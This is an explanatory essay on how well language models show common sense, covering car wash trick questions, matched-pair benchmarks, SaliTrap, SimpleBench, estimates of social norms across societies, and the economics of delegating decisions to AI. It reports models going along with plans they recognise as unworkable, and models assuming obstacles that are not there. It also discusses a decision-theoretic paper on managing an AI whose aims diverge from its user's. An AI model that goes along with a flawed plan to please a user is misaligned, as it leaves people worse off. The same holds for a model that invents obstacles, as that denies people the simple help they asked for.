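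They then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. Someone who has understood the car wash question ignores the distance, so their score would stay below zero throughout. None of the models behaved like this. Each model's car wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee curve, but was lower:

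s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. For example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and +4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. Both scores fell as the distance grew, and the shortest tested distance at which the model favoured driving was 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The goal of washing the car shifted the model towards driving, but it would still have recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

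GPT-OSS-120B answered the famous car wash question correctly, but for a poor reason. It barely favoured walking even to get coffee 10 metres away, with a score of +0.9, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Its correct answer was a badly misleading guide to its performance on a larger set of questions by Li and colleagues, where it got only 31.7% right when something had to be at the destination, as the car must be at a car wash.

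The test was unnatural because the models had to answer in one word without writing out any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away. Qwen3.5-27B favoured the wrong answer on all 18 prompts about the car, but when it could write out an answer, it correctly answered 78.3% of the comparable questions in the larger set. The curves therefore show which answer a model favours at first, which some models apparently correct as they write.

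### The same question without the catch

The larger set contains 142 questions with an unstated obstacle. For example, someone plans to carry a sofa home on foot, or the shop is closed or doesn't offer the service. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on these questions, but only 61.5% when the obstacle was that something had to be at the destination. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the tempting detail, such as a very short distance, became weaker.

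A correct answer on such a test can also mislead. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to answer "drive" to every question of this kind. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would distinguish these cases, because the right answer is then to walk. Most tests don't include such a question. BrainBench, by Yuzhe Tang, consists of 100 brainteasers like the car wash question and scores each one in isolation, according to Li and colleagues. A model could therefore score well on it by assuming that every question has a catch.

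Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Ten models answered each version seven times. The average in the table below gives equal weight to the two versions, so a model that always answered as if there were an obstacle would score 50%.

| | Right when there is an obstacle | Right when there is none | Average |
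|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93.3% |

All ten models assumed an obstacle that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real obstacle, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth on the paired test because it so often chose the harder option when the easier one would have worked. Hiring a van to move a lamp is less embarrassing than walking to a car wash, but it is still poor judgement and probably costs more.

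The models still had trouble with questions in which something had to be at the destination. They noticed the obstacle 73% of the time in those questions and at least 92% of the time in every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

The human figures are probably too high. Five people, from a pool of 22, rated each version, and a question was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidates and dropped 41. Some had disputable answers, such as whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool. One relied on a rule about passport appointments that most people don't know. Dropping such questions removes many of the cases where people would have disagreed or been wrong, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-point lead is not evidence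 that its judgement is better or worse than people's. The test also uses the consensus standard, because it counts whichever answer the raters preferred as the right one.

Li and colleagues ran this test in July 2026, and it didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Knowing about the obstacle and planning anyway

A model might miss an obstacle because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Wu and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes with a benchmark called SaliTrap. It contains 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, and each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A good answer points out the problem and does not supply a plan that ignores it.

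Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, eight models were below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 was lowest at 8.8%. The models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a request increased. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, meaning that conspicuous details lead a model to calculate instead of considering whether the plan can work at all.

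These figures don't measure how often models fail in daily life, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had produced failures while they were building the benchmark. They had a strong model try each request, and if it spotted the trap in a naturally worded one, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

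GLM-5.1 went along with the flawed plan without objecting in 28.6% of cases. In another 44.0%, it recognised the problem but helped anyway, which it did more often than it avoided the trap (27.1%). For Claude Opus 4.7, the corresponding figures were 31.1% and 13.5%. When Wu and colleagues asked the models that had complied in this way about the obstacle alone, without the misleading task, the models could usually supply the relevant fact. For example, a model that calculates how many trips it takes to move ten litres of water with a slotted spoon may be able to state, when asked directly, that the water will run out through the slots.

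McCarthy's distinction between common sense knowledge and common sense ability fits this well, because these models have much of the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The failures differ, though. An answer that mentions the holes in the spoon and then counts the trips at least gives the reader a chance to notice the mistake. That mistake may also come less from a lack of common sense than from a tendency to go along with whatever the user asks.

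### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If a model already has the knowledge, a reminder might be enough to make the model use it. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Heejin Jo in which structured prompts improved accuracy on the car wash question, and Wu and colleagues report that short added instructions substantially close the gap on SaliTrap. These results are encouraging, but a prompt could take a model from always failing the car wash question to always passing it merely by making "drive" its usual answer. An instruction that made a model look for a trap in every request could raise its SaliTrap score but also make it tiresome with ordinary requests.

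Li and colleagues checked for this. In one prompt, they told the model to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal. This prompt raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8% on the full set of 500, from which the 142 came. But on the matched pairs, it barely changed GPT-5.4's ability to notice real obstacles and increased the rate of imaginary ones by about five percentage points.

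With the same prompt, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because the model did much better on questions where the obstacle had been removed. On questions with a real obstacle, which the prompt was supposed to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

When three general prompts were each tried on four models, only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement on the pairs, of about four points. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 much worse, raising its rate of imaginary obstacles by 31 points.

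Stating the missing fact helped the models that tended to overlook it. Llama 4 Scout improved by 16 points when the question mentioned, for example, that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This isn't much use in practice, because a person who knows which fact to add doesn't need the model's advice.

Grading the answers is also harder than it looks. Researchers often have one language model grade another, and they may tell the grader what each question is testing. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the hidden obstacle for each pair and had it grade answers to both versions. On the versions without the obstacle, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

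### SimpleBench and the nine people

The car wash studies tested models at one point in time, while SimpleBench, which Philip of AI Explained created, has tracked them since 2024. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, there are 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average accuracy over five runs.

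| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| September 2026 (unconfirmed) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| Human baseline | Nine people | 83.7% |

Random guessing on SimpleBench's six-option trick questions would score about 16.7%. GPT-4o mini scored only 10.7% in the November 2025 table, so the questions must have steered it towards wrong answers, as they were designed to do. The leading models have since become much harder to trick.

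It is less clear whether any model has outscored the nine people who set the human baseline, because that claim rests on an unconfirmed copy of the leaderboard. SimpleBench's introduction still lists Claude Fable as the top model, with the 81.9% that the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported in June. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, reproduces a leaderboard collected on 8 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 on 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro on 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra on 83.6%. Tabbit labels these figures unverified because it could not recheck the original. Both sets of figures may be right, since Philip announced in his newsletter, Signal to Noise, that new scores would appear on a separate page before they reached the SimpleBench site.

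Confirming the copy wouldn't settle much, because the human baseline is so uncertain. Tabbit says that the nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would put the human average between about 79% and 89%, a range that includes the scores of all the leading models. The true range is wider, because answers from the same person are not independent and nine people are a small sample. If the nine also covered the whole set between them, as Tabbit says, at least 201 of the 213 questions had only one human answer each, which is too few to show whether people agree on them.

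Early expectations of human scores may have been too high. An early version of the site, by Philip, claimed that English speakers "can score 90%+", which may be true of some people but is well above the average of the nine volunteers. But volunteers sometimes answer carelessly, and in such a small group a few distracted participants could lower the average. Epoch AI calls the baseline provisional, which seems right.

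The early site also described the questions as fully private, so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Tabbit reports that the project now offers a public set of questions to download. A higher score may therefore reflect familiarity with the questions as well as better judgement, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much is due to familiarity. The problem is worse for the car wash question, since millions of people may have seen it along with the answer. Matched pairs partly solve this, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will get the gift card version wrong.

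### Everyday inference and textbook logic

A trick question can also have a debatable answer. The car wash question doesn't specify where the car is. If a friend has already dropped it off at the car wash, the owner can walk. Almost everyone assumes that the car is at home, because otherwise there would be little reason to ask. In textbook logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every situation where the premises are true, so "drive" doesn't follow.

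Everyday inference often goes beyond logic. Suppose a mother tells her son, "If you tidy your room, you can watch a film." Strictly, she hasn't said what happens if he doesn't tidy it, but he knows that he won't be allowed to watch a film in that case.

People also withdraw conclusions when they learn something new, which textbook logic doesn't allow, as the frame problem showed. Someone who expects Ann to be at the library because she has an essay to write will reconsider on hearing that the library is closed for repairs.

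A model trained heavily on proofs and programs might come to prefer the textbook reading. That reading is correct in a logic exam, but a babysitter who asks whether the boy can watch the film with his room still untidy needs to know what the mother meant. "Her statement doesn't exclude it" is a bad answer by both the consensus standard and the considered standard. Most adults can use either reading to some extent and can tell from the setting which one is wanted. A model that was excellent at one but couldn't switch would lack a part of common sense, even if each of its answers was defensible under that reading.

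A fair test therefore has to make the intended reading clear. SimpleBench does this by instructing models to choose the "most realistic answer". Li and colleagues' flat tyre errand is less fair. They count driving as correct for someone who lives 80 metres from a tyre shop, although their own list of everyday obstacles includes driving on a flat tyre as something that doesn't work. A sensible person might well walk over and ask for help, so researchers can also misjudge what is obvious. Their main finding still holds, because the car wash and petrol station errands gave similar curves.

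### What would show that the gap has closed

On SimpleBench, the best models already score too close to the nine people for anyone to say who is ahead. On questions where something has to be at the destination, there was still a clear gap in July 2026 for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested. Newer models may have closed it, and testing them on the same 100 pairs would be an easy way to find out.

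Stronger evidence would need new questions, written after the models were trained and based on decisions people face. Researchers would not select questions because a model failed them, or discard those on which people disagreed. Each question would have a matched version without the obstacle, and the models would answer in their own words instead of picking from a list. Several hundred people would answer the same questions in the same way. The gap would have closed if the models did at least as well as a typical person on both versions, even in the models' weakest category.

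The test would also have to be large. If a model and a group of people each correctly answered about 93% of 1,000 separate questions, the difference between their scores would still be uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

Even a good result on such a test might not last. Language models had beaten the Winograd schemas by 2019, but seven years later most of their successors failed on a question about a car wash. It would be more convincing if many people spent a year looking, perhaps for a prize, for simple questions that most adults get right and the best models get wrong, and found hardly any.

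## Whether models judge social situations better than people

Answers about social situations are harder to mark than answers about the car wash. Nearly everyone agrees, on reflection, that the car has to be there, but whether it is rude to read on a date depends largely on what people think of it, and they may disagree. Any claim that a model judges such matters better than people therefore depends on how far people agree.

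### How much common sense people share

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania measured common sense in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense* (2024). They gathered 4,407 short statements from sources such as news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and databases built for AI, and recruited 2,046 people online, nearly all in the United States. Each person saw 50 statements picked at random and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

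Nguyen and colleagues, who include Whiting and Watts, reuse this survey and give examples. Of the people who saw "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, and all of them expected most others to agree. But only 12 of 21 people agreed with the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

Whiting and Watts combine the answers to the two questions into a score called commonsensicality. Let d be the share of people who agree with a statement. The statement's consensus is

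c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Its awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority takes. Its commonsensicality is

m = √(c × a)

One survey statement was that experience is imperative to run a country. Nineteen of the 22 people who saw it agreed, so d is about 0.86 and c is about 0.73. Twenty-one expected most people to agree, so a is about 0.95. The product of c and a is about 0.69, and its square root is 0.83, so the statement is 83% commonsensical.

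A person's score works in a similar way. Suppose someone rates 50 statements, sides with the majority on 40 of them and correctly predicts the majority on 45. Their consensus is 80%, their awareness is 90%, and their commonsensicality is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. A cook who knows that searing a steak doesn't seal in the juices loses a mark for consensus, because most people think it does, but she still gets the mark for awareness if she knows that most people think so.

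People's scores vary widely, and those who read others' emotions well tend to score higher. Agreement also depends on the subject. Statements of fact scored about nine points higher on average than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life. In audits that Nguyen and colleagues cite, new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers that common-sense benchmarks treat as correct.

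### Estimating what Americans find appropriate

Models do very well at one social task, estimating how acceptable Americans find a behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and whistling, with 15 situations, such as a bus ride, a job interview and a family dinner, to produce 555 scenarios. It used ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

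Strimling and colleagues then asked GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since retired, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average. They also calculated how far each participant's own ratings were from the average, and all 555 people were further away than GPT-4.5. People could give only whole numbers, but even when the model's estimates were rounded, it was closer to the average than 553 of them. Three later models did nearly as well.

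| Model | Average error, in points | People it outperformed | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates correlated slightly better with people's ratings. This can happen if a model orders scenarios by acceptability much as people do but rates many of them a little too high or too low.

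Some of the mistakes were large. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was even lower, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was also too low, and GPT-5's was too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took the phrase to mean reading hymns or scripture with everyone else. The low estimates would make more sense for someone reading a novel during the sermon.

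All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there. Mumbling is probably the politest way to talk during a film, although it sounds bad in general. Across the whole set, when one model's estimate was too high, the others' tended to be too high as well.

The comparison with people was not quite fair, because the participants gave their own ratings of the behaviour and nobody asked them to guess the average. Suppose Ann knows that most people don't mind swearing in a bar, but she does. If the average is 7 and she gives it a 3, her honest answer counts as an error of four points. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is more a report of a shared norm than a personal preference. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for praying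 aloud on a bus, where a person's own religion probably affects the answer.

The same research group later made the fairer comparison in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), which had both 320 people and six models estimate the averages. The models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as though they were judging each behaviour simply right or wrong rather than estimating an average.

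Pooling people's estimates made them much more accurate because people made different errors, as the averaging identity would suggest. Pooling the models' estimates helped very little, because the models made similar errors to one another. Combining people and models worked substantially better than using either alone. Models therefore seem to estimate average American opinion about everyday behaviour better than a typical American does, and the unequal tasks in the first study don't explain this result.

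### Why most models scored below the typical person in another study

Nguyen and colleagues got a much less favourable result for models. They put Whiting and Watts's two questions to 35 models and scored each model as if it were a survey participant. They compared each model with each person using only the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third.

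The difference between the studies is partly due to the task. Strimling and colleagues asked the models only for predictions, but half of a commonsensicality score depends on sharing the majority's opinion. Claude 3 Opus, for example, lost a mark for consensus because it disagreed that 80% of success is showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Nine of the 21 people also disagreed, so this is hardly evidence of bad judgement.

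However, the task can't be the whole explanation. Whiting and Watts's second question also requires a prediction, and most models did about as well on it as on the first, usually giving the same answer to both.

The material probably matters more. Most people can picture whistling in a lift, but many of the 4,407 statements are vaguer, such as "Rudeness is the weak man's imitation of strength". Almost all the models scored higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only statements about facts or the physical world, and lower when they counted only figures of speech or statements about social life. The question was also vaguer because it referred to "most other people" without saying which people, whereas Strimling and colleagues told the models to estimate Americans' ratings.

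The scoring was also harsher. On a scale from 0 to 9, an estimate of 5.8 is nearly right if the average is 6.2. But if 11 of 23 people agree with a statement, a model that predicts a majority in favour is wrong, even though it would have been right if one more person had agreed. People also had a small advantage, because their own answers helped to determine the majority. Nguyen and colleagues used another calculation to account for this, and their findings held up.

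Many of the 35 models are old, including versions of Llama 2, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3. Newer models might do better, but age doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-5 was in both studies. It outperformed about 99% of people at estimating ratings of behaviour, but on commonsensicality, according to Nguyen and colleagues, much smaller models did about as well as the GPT-4 and GPT-5 family or better. Models that people prefer to chat with did not reliably score higher either.

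Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could stand in for a population. If a model's probability of answering yes to a statement was 90%, they treated this as a prediction that 90% of people would agree. They then scored each statement's commonsensicality from the model's answers and compared this with the score from people's answers. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

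They compare this with a correlation of 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so much of the mismatch was due to chance. The usual correction for small samples implies that a perfect forecaster could have reached a correlation of about 0.87 with the full sample, so the best model was further from the best possible score than the comparison with 0.60 suggests. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, as if nearly everyone would answer alike.

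The two studies are compatible if models are good at estimating how Americans feel about familiar, concrete behaviour and much less reliable about loosely worded opinions. Neither study directly tests whether a model would handle a social situation well.

### Predicting a group's opinion and judging better than the group

A model could beat every participant in the study by Strimling and colleagues without judging social situations better than people do as a group. The answer key was the group's average, so the group's error was zero by definition, while GPT-4.5's was 0.68. Similarly, a pollster may predict an election better than any voter without knowing which candidate would govern best.

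Scoring a model against a group's average rating penalises it even when it judges better than the group. In an office where nobody leaves before the manager does, staff might on average rate leaving at half past five a 3 out of 9. A model that rated it 8, because no work depends on staying, would be five points out, and could get full marks only by answering 3.

An average also hides who disagrees. Suppose half the guests at a family dinner would rate bringing a dog 9 and the other half would rate it 0. The average is 4.5, a rating nobody gave, and a host who took it to mean that no one would mind much would upset half the guests. The host needs to know what these guests think. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tried to separate personal choices from cultural norms and found that people's judgements vary too much within a culture for one national label to fit.

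People also have to judge what to do once someone has broken a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people expect to happen then, including who will enforce the norm and how. If a man talks loudly through a film, for example, somebody might confront him, or the whole row might put up with it. The study found that people preferred restraint however the researchers framed the question, while the models tended to favour action. A model with this bias might correctly classify talking through a film as rude and still give poor advice about what to do.

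*Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether models can use norms to work out which object a person means during physical tasks such as cleaning and tidying. For instance, someone who says "pass me that cup" while loading the dishwasher probably means a dirty one. Even the strongest models tested had trouble with such norms.

### Norms in ninety societies

The American results might not hold elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) tested four models on data from 90 societies. The data came from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey in which 25,422 people rated 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. The models had to estimate the average rating in each society.

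The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as people's ratings did. If the survey put two countries two points apart on singing in a park, for example, a typical model would put them less than one point apart, and might put them in the wrong order. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the correlation between the estimates and the ratings across all the societies. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Allowing for noise in the data raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

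| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the survey's | Average correlation across societies | Respondents outperformed in an average society | Lowest and highest society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% | 2% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% | 4% and 99% |

GPT-5 had outperformed about 99% of the Americans in the earlier study. The studies used different scenarios and scales, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the drop is large.

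The models were much better at ranking scenarios within one society, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. Some behaviours are more acceptable than others nearly everywhere, and the models largely got this right. They were weak at judging how societies differ, doing best on kissing and flirting and worst on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences when someone finds the behaviour vulgar.

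Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the differences between their answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When a prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth to its estimates for Australia. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than people did.

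About 70% of survey respondents in a typical society were students, but this unrepresentative sampling is unlikely to explain the result. Where there were enough students to check, their average ratings were almost the same as those of the full sample, and telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings made it barely more accurate.

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East.

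Even so, a model may be useful to a traveller. Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with people who live in each society, and a newly arrived visitor would probably do worse than those people. The comparison doesn't show whether the visitor would also do worse than the model, but that would be fairly easy to test.

### Choosing a response and giving advice

A situational judgement test gets closer to practical judgement, because the test-taker has to choose what to do. It describes a difficult situation, often at work, and offers several responses. For example, if a colleague takes credit for your idea in a meeting, you could object at once, speak to her afterwards, tell the manager or let it go. Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, describes a study in which three chatbots (Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant)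 were better than human participants at picking the most effective responses. Those chatbots are now nearly two years out of date, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

However, a panel of experts usually decides which response is most effective, so a high score again means agreement with a group, though a better-qualified one. Employers use these tests because people who score well tend to do somewhat better at work, but the same may not be true of chatbots. The test also supplies the options, whereas in an actual meeting the hard part may be noticing that a colleague has gone quiet.

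Researchers can avoid this last problem by letting people and models answer in their own words. A project described by Aarhus University does this with social dilemmas. It found more agreement on some topics, such as disputes between neighbours and problems in shared homes, than on others.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from an ethicist who writes a column for The New York Times. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

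As the word "perceived" in the title indicates, the raters judged how good the advice seemed, not what happened to anyone who followed it. They also weren't the people whose lives the advice concerned, so the study doesn't meet the considered standard either. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so we should expect high ratings even if the advice worked no better than a columnist's. Columnists have to interest a large readership as well as help the person who wrote in, so they might give plainer and more useful advice in private.

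### What would show better judgement

A modest improvement would be to have models predict how a particular person will react. Before someone sends a difficult message, the sender, a friend and a model would each write down a prediction of the recipient's reaction. The recipient would then describe their reaction without having seen the predictions. A model could do better than any group of people on this test, because predictions would be checked against the recipient's reaction rather than the group's opinion. But predicting someone's reaction well isn't enough to decide what to say to them.

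To test this, researchers would need people with real decisions to make, such as whether to tell a flatmate that her boyfriend stays over too often. A model and a panel of sensible people would receive the same facts and each recommend what to do. An editor would then rewrite both recommendations in the same style and at the same length, so that neither benefited from better prose.

The useful cases are those in which the model and the panel disagree. In each, a coin toss would decide which recommendation the person received. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, which is the gap that Dominitz and Manski describe. But with enough people, the two groups should be alike except for the advice, so the researchers could compare the groups' results. People could ignore the advice, and the researchers would still count them in their assigned group.

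Three months later, the researchers would ask both flatmates how things had gone and whether, in hindsight, they endorsed the decision. These questions would cover both the outcome standard and the considered standard. Neither flatmate would know whether the advice had come from the model or the panel. If the people who received the model's advice did better, the model would have been right in cases where sensible people disagreed with it. The studies above could not have shown this, because they scored models by how closely their answers matched people's opinions or by how good their advice seemed.

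The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 65% of the people who received the model's advice later endorsed their decision, and 55% of those who received the panel's did. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 9.5 points, so the result would barely be distinguishable from chance. With 800 in each group, it would be about 4.8 points.

The choice of panel would also matter. Strangers who have read a summary are easier to beat than friends who have known both flatmates for years, so a model that did better than the strangers might still give worse advice than the friend most people would ask first.

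## When it is reasonable to hand a decision to a better judge

Even if a model gave better advice about flatmates than a panel of sensible people, it might be unwise to let it decide such matters by itself. Letting another person or system decide on one's behalf is called delegation. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström asked when a person in charge should let somebody better informed make the choice. They were mostly thinking of managers and workers, but the basic model applies just as well to everyday decisions, such as planning a dinner party.

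### Accuracy, bias and blunders

A host has to decide how many portions of food to order. The ideal number is the one she would choose if she knew everything relevant, including how hungry the guests will be. The loss from an order is the square of its distance from the ideal number, so an error of one portion gives a loss of 1 and an error of three gives a loss of 9.

Her guesses are right on average but typically miss by about three portions, which gives them a variance of 9. That is also her average loss. A caterer who has fed hundreds of parties typically misses his target by only one portion, a variance of 1. But he hates running out, so he aims two portions higher than she would want. This systematic distance between what a delegate aims at and what the person delegating wants is the delegate's bias. The average loss from letting him decide is

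average loss = variance + bias²

The two parts add up because his random misses average zero. Here the total is 1 + 4 = 5, which is less than 9, so the host should let him order. If he aimed three portions too high, the total would be 1 + 9 = 10, and she should order the food herself even though he knows far more about appetites.

Suppose the bias is two again, but the caterer also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blunder that causes a loss of 5,000, such as serving peanut sauce to a guest with a peanut allergy. This adds 5 to his average loss and reverses the first answer.

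| Who orders | Variance | Bias squared | Blunders | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Caterer with a bias of 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Caterer with a bias of 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Caterer with a bias of 2 who may blunder | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The host should still order the food herself, even though the last caterer has better judgement than she does by most ordinary measures and she would be glad to have hired him on 999 evenings out of 1,000.

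That fourth column is the main way failures of common sense affect the decision to delegate. People hardly ever make these mistakes, so they don't think to guard against them, and the mistakes count for little in an average test score. In this example, the caterer is worth hiring only if he blunders less than once in 1,250 parties.

The host can also make serious mistakes. If she would forget the allergy at one party in 2,000, her average loss rises from 9 to 11.5, and she should hire him after all. A machine that occasionally does something absurd may therefore still be the better choice for someone who is tired or forgetful.

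The exact figures depend on squaring the losses, which builds in risk aversion by making large misses count for much more than small ones. The general lesson probably depends less on that assumption, since Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results about delegation require risk aversion.

### Taking advice or setting limits

The host could also ask the caterer how much to order and then decide for herself. If she knew that he always added two portions, she could subtract them and reduce her average loss to 1. But a caterer who expected her to subtract two might add four.

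Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a person does better to hand a decision to a better-informed party than to ask that party for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that a biased adviser distorts the information by much more than a biased delegate distorts the decision.

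That argument holds only if the adviser slants his advice to get his way. If a machine reported its honest estimates even when its aims were slightly off, taking its advice could be better than letting it decide. Its honesty would then be worth more to the host than another small gain in accuracy.

She can also delegate within limits. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof studied this in a laboratory game in which a manager needs one of three projects, A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four possible circumstances they are in. In three of them, both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise.

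Suppose a manager and a selfish worker have a 60% chance of wanting the same thing. The manager earns an average of 60 points by letting the worker choose any option, 64 by simply picking A, and 70 by ruling out C and letting the worker choose from the rest. If the chance of agreement is 90%, letting the worker choose any option is best. In the experiment, managers who delegated set tighter limits when interests were less aligned, but many managers kept the decision and relied on the worker's messages. This often worked reasonably well, because workers mostly told the truth except when interests conflicted.

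Common sense is well suited to setting limits on what a machine may choose. Most people can't say which of 200 restaurants would suit six friends best, but they can easily rule out anything over £40 a head or more than an hour away. The machine can then choose among the rest. But nobody lists every unacceptable option in advance, so some absurd ones will remain.

A veto could catch those blunders, but Dessein found that keeping one typically leaves the person in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That result applies when the person in charge knows less than the delegate, whereas a host checking the menu for peanuts knows as much as the caterer does, or more. If she catches four blunders in five, the average loss from them falls from 5 to 1 and the total from 10 to 6, so hiring him makes sense again. But she has to limit herself to those blunders, because if she also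 trims any order that looks too large, she brings her own errors back.

### One kind of decision or all of them

The size of the caterer's bias was known, but Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider a person who is unsure what an AI system believes and wants. They weigh its accuracy, how closely its aims match hers, and its reach (the range of options open to it).

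An extended version, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), gives an example in which Alice can open or leave a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob learns one of the amounts that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But his payoff from opening the box is hers plus 4 half the time and hers minus 3 otherwise, so he sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones. This lowers her average by about 0.42, to 1.92, which is more than the 0.33 she gains from his information, so she should decide for herself.

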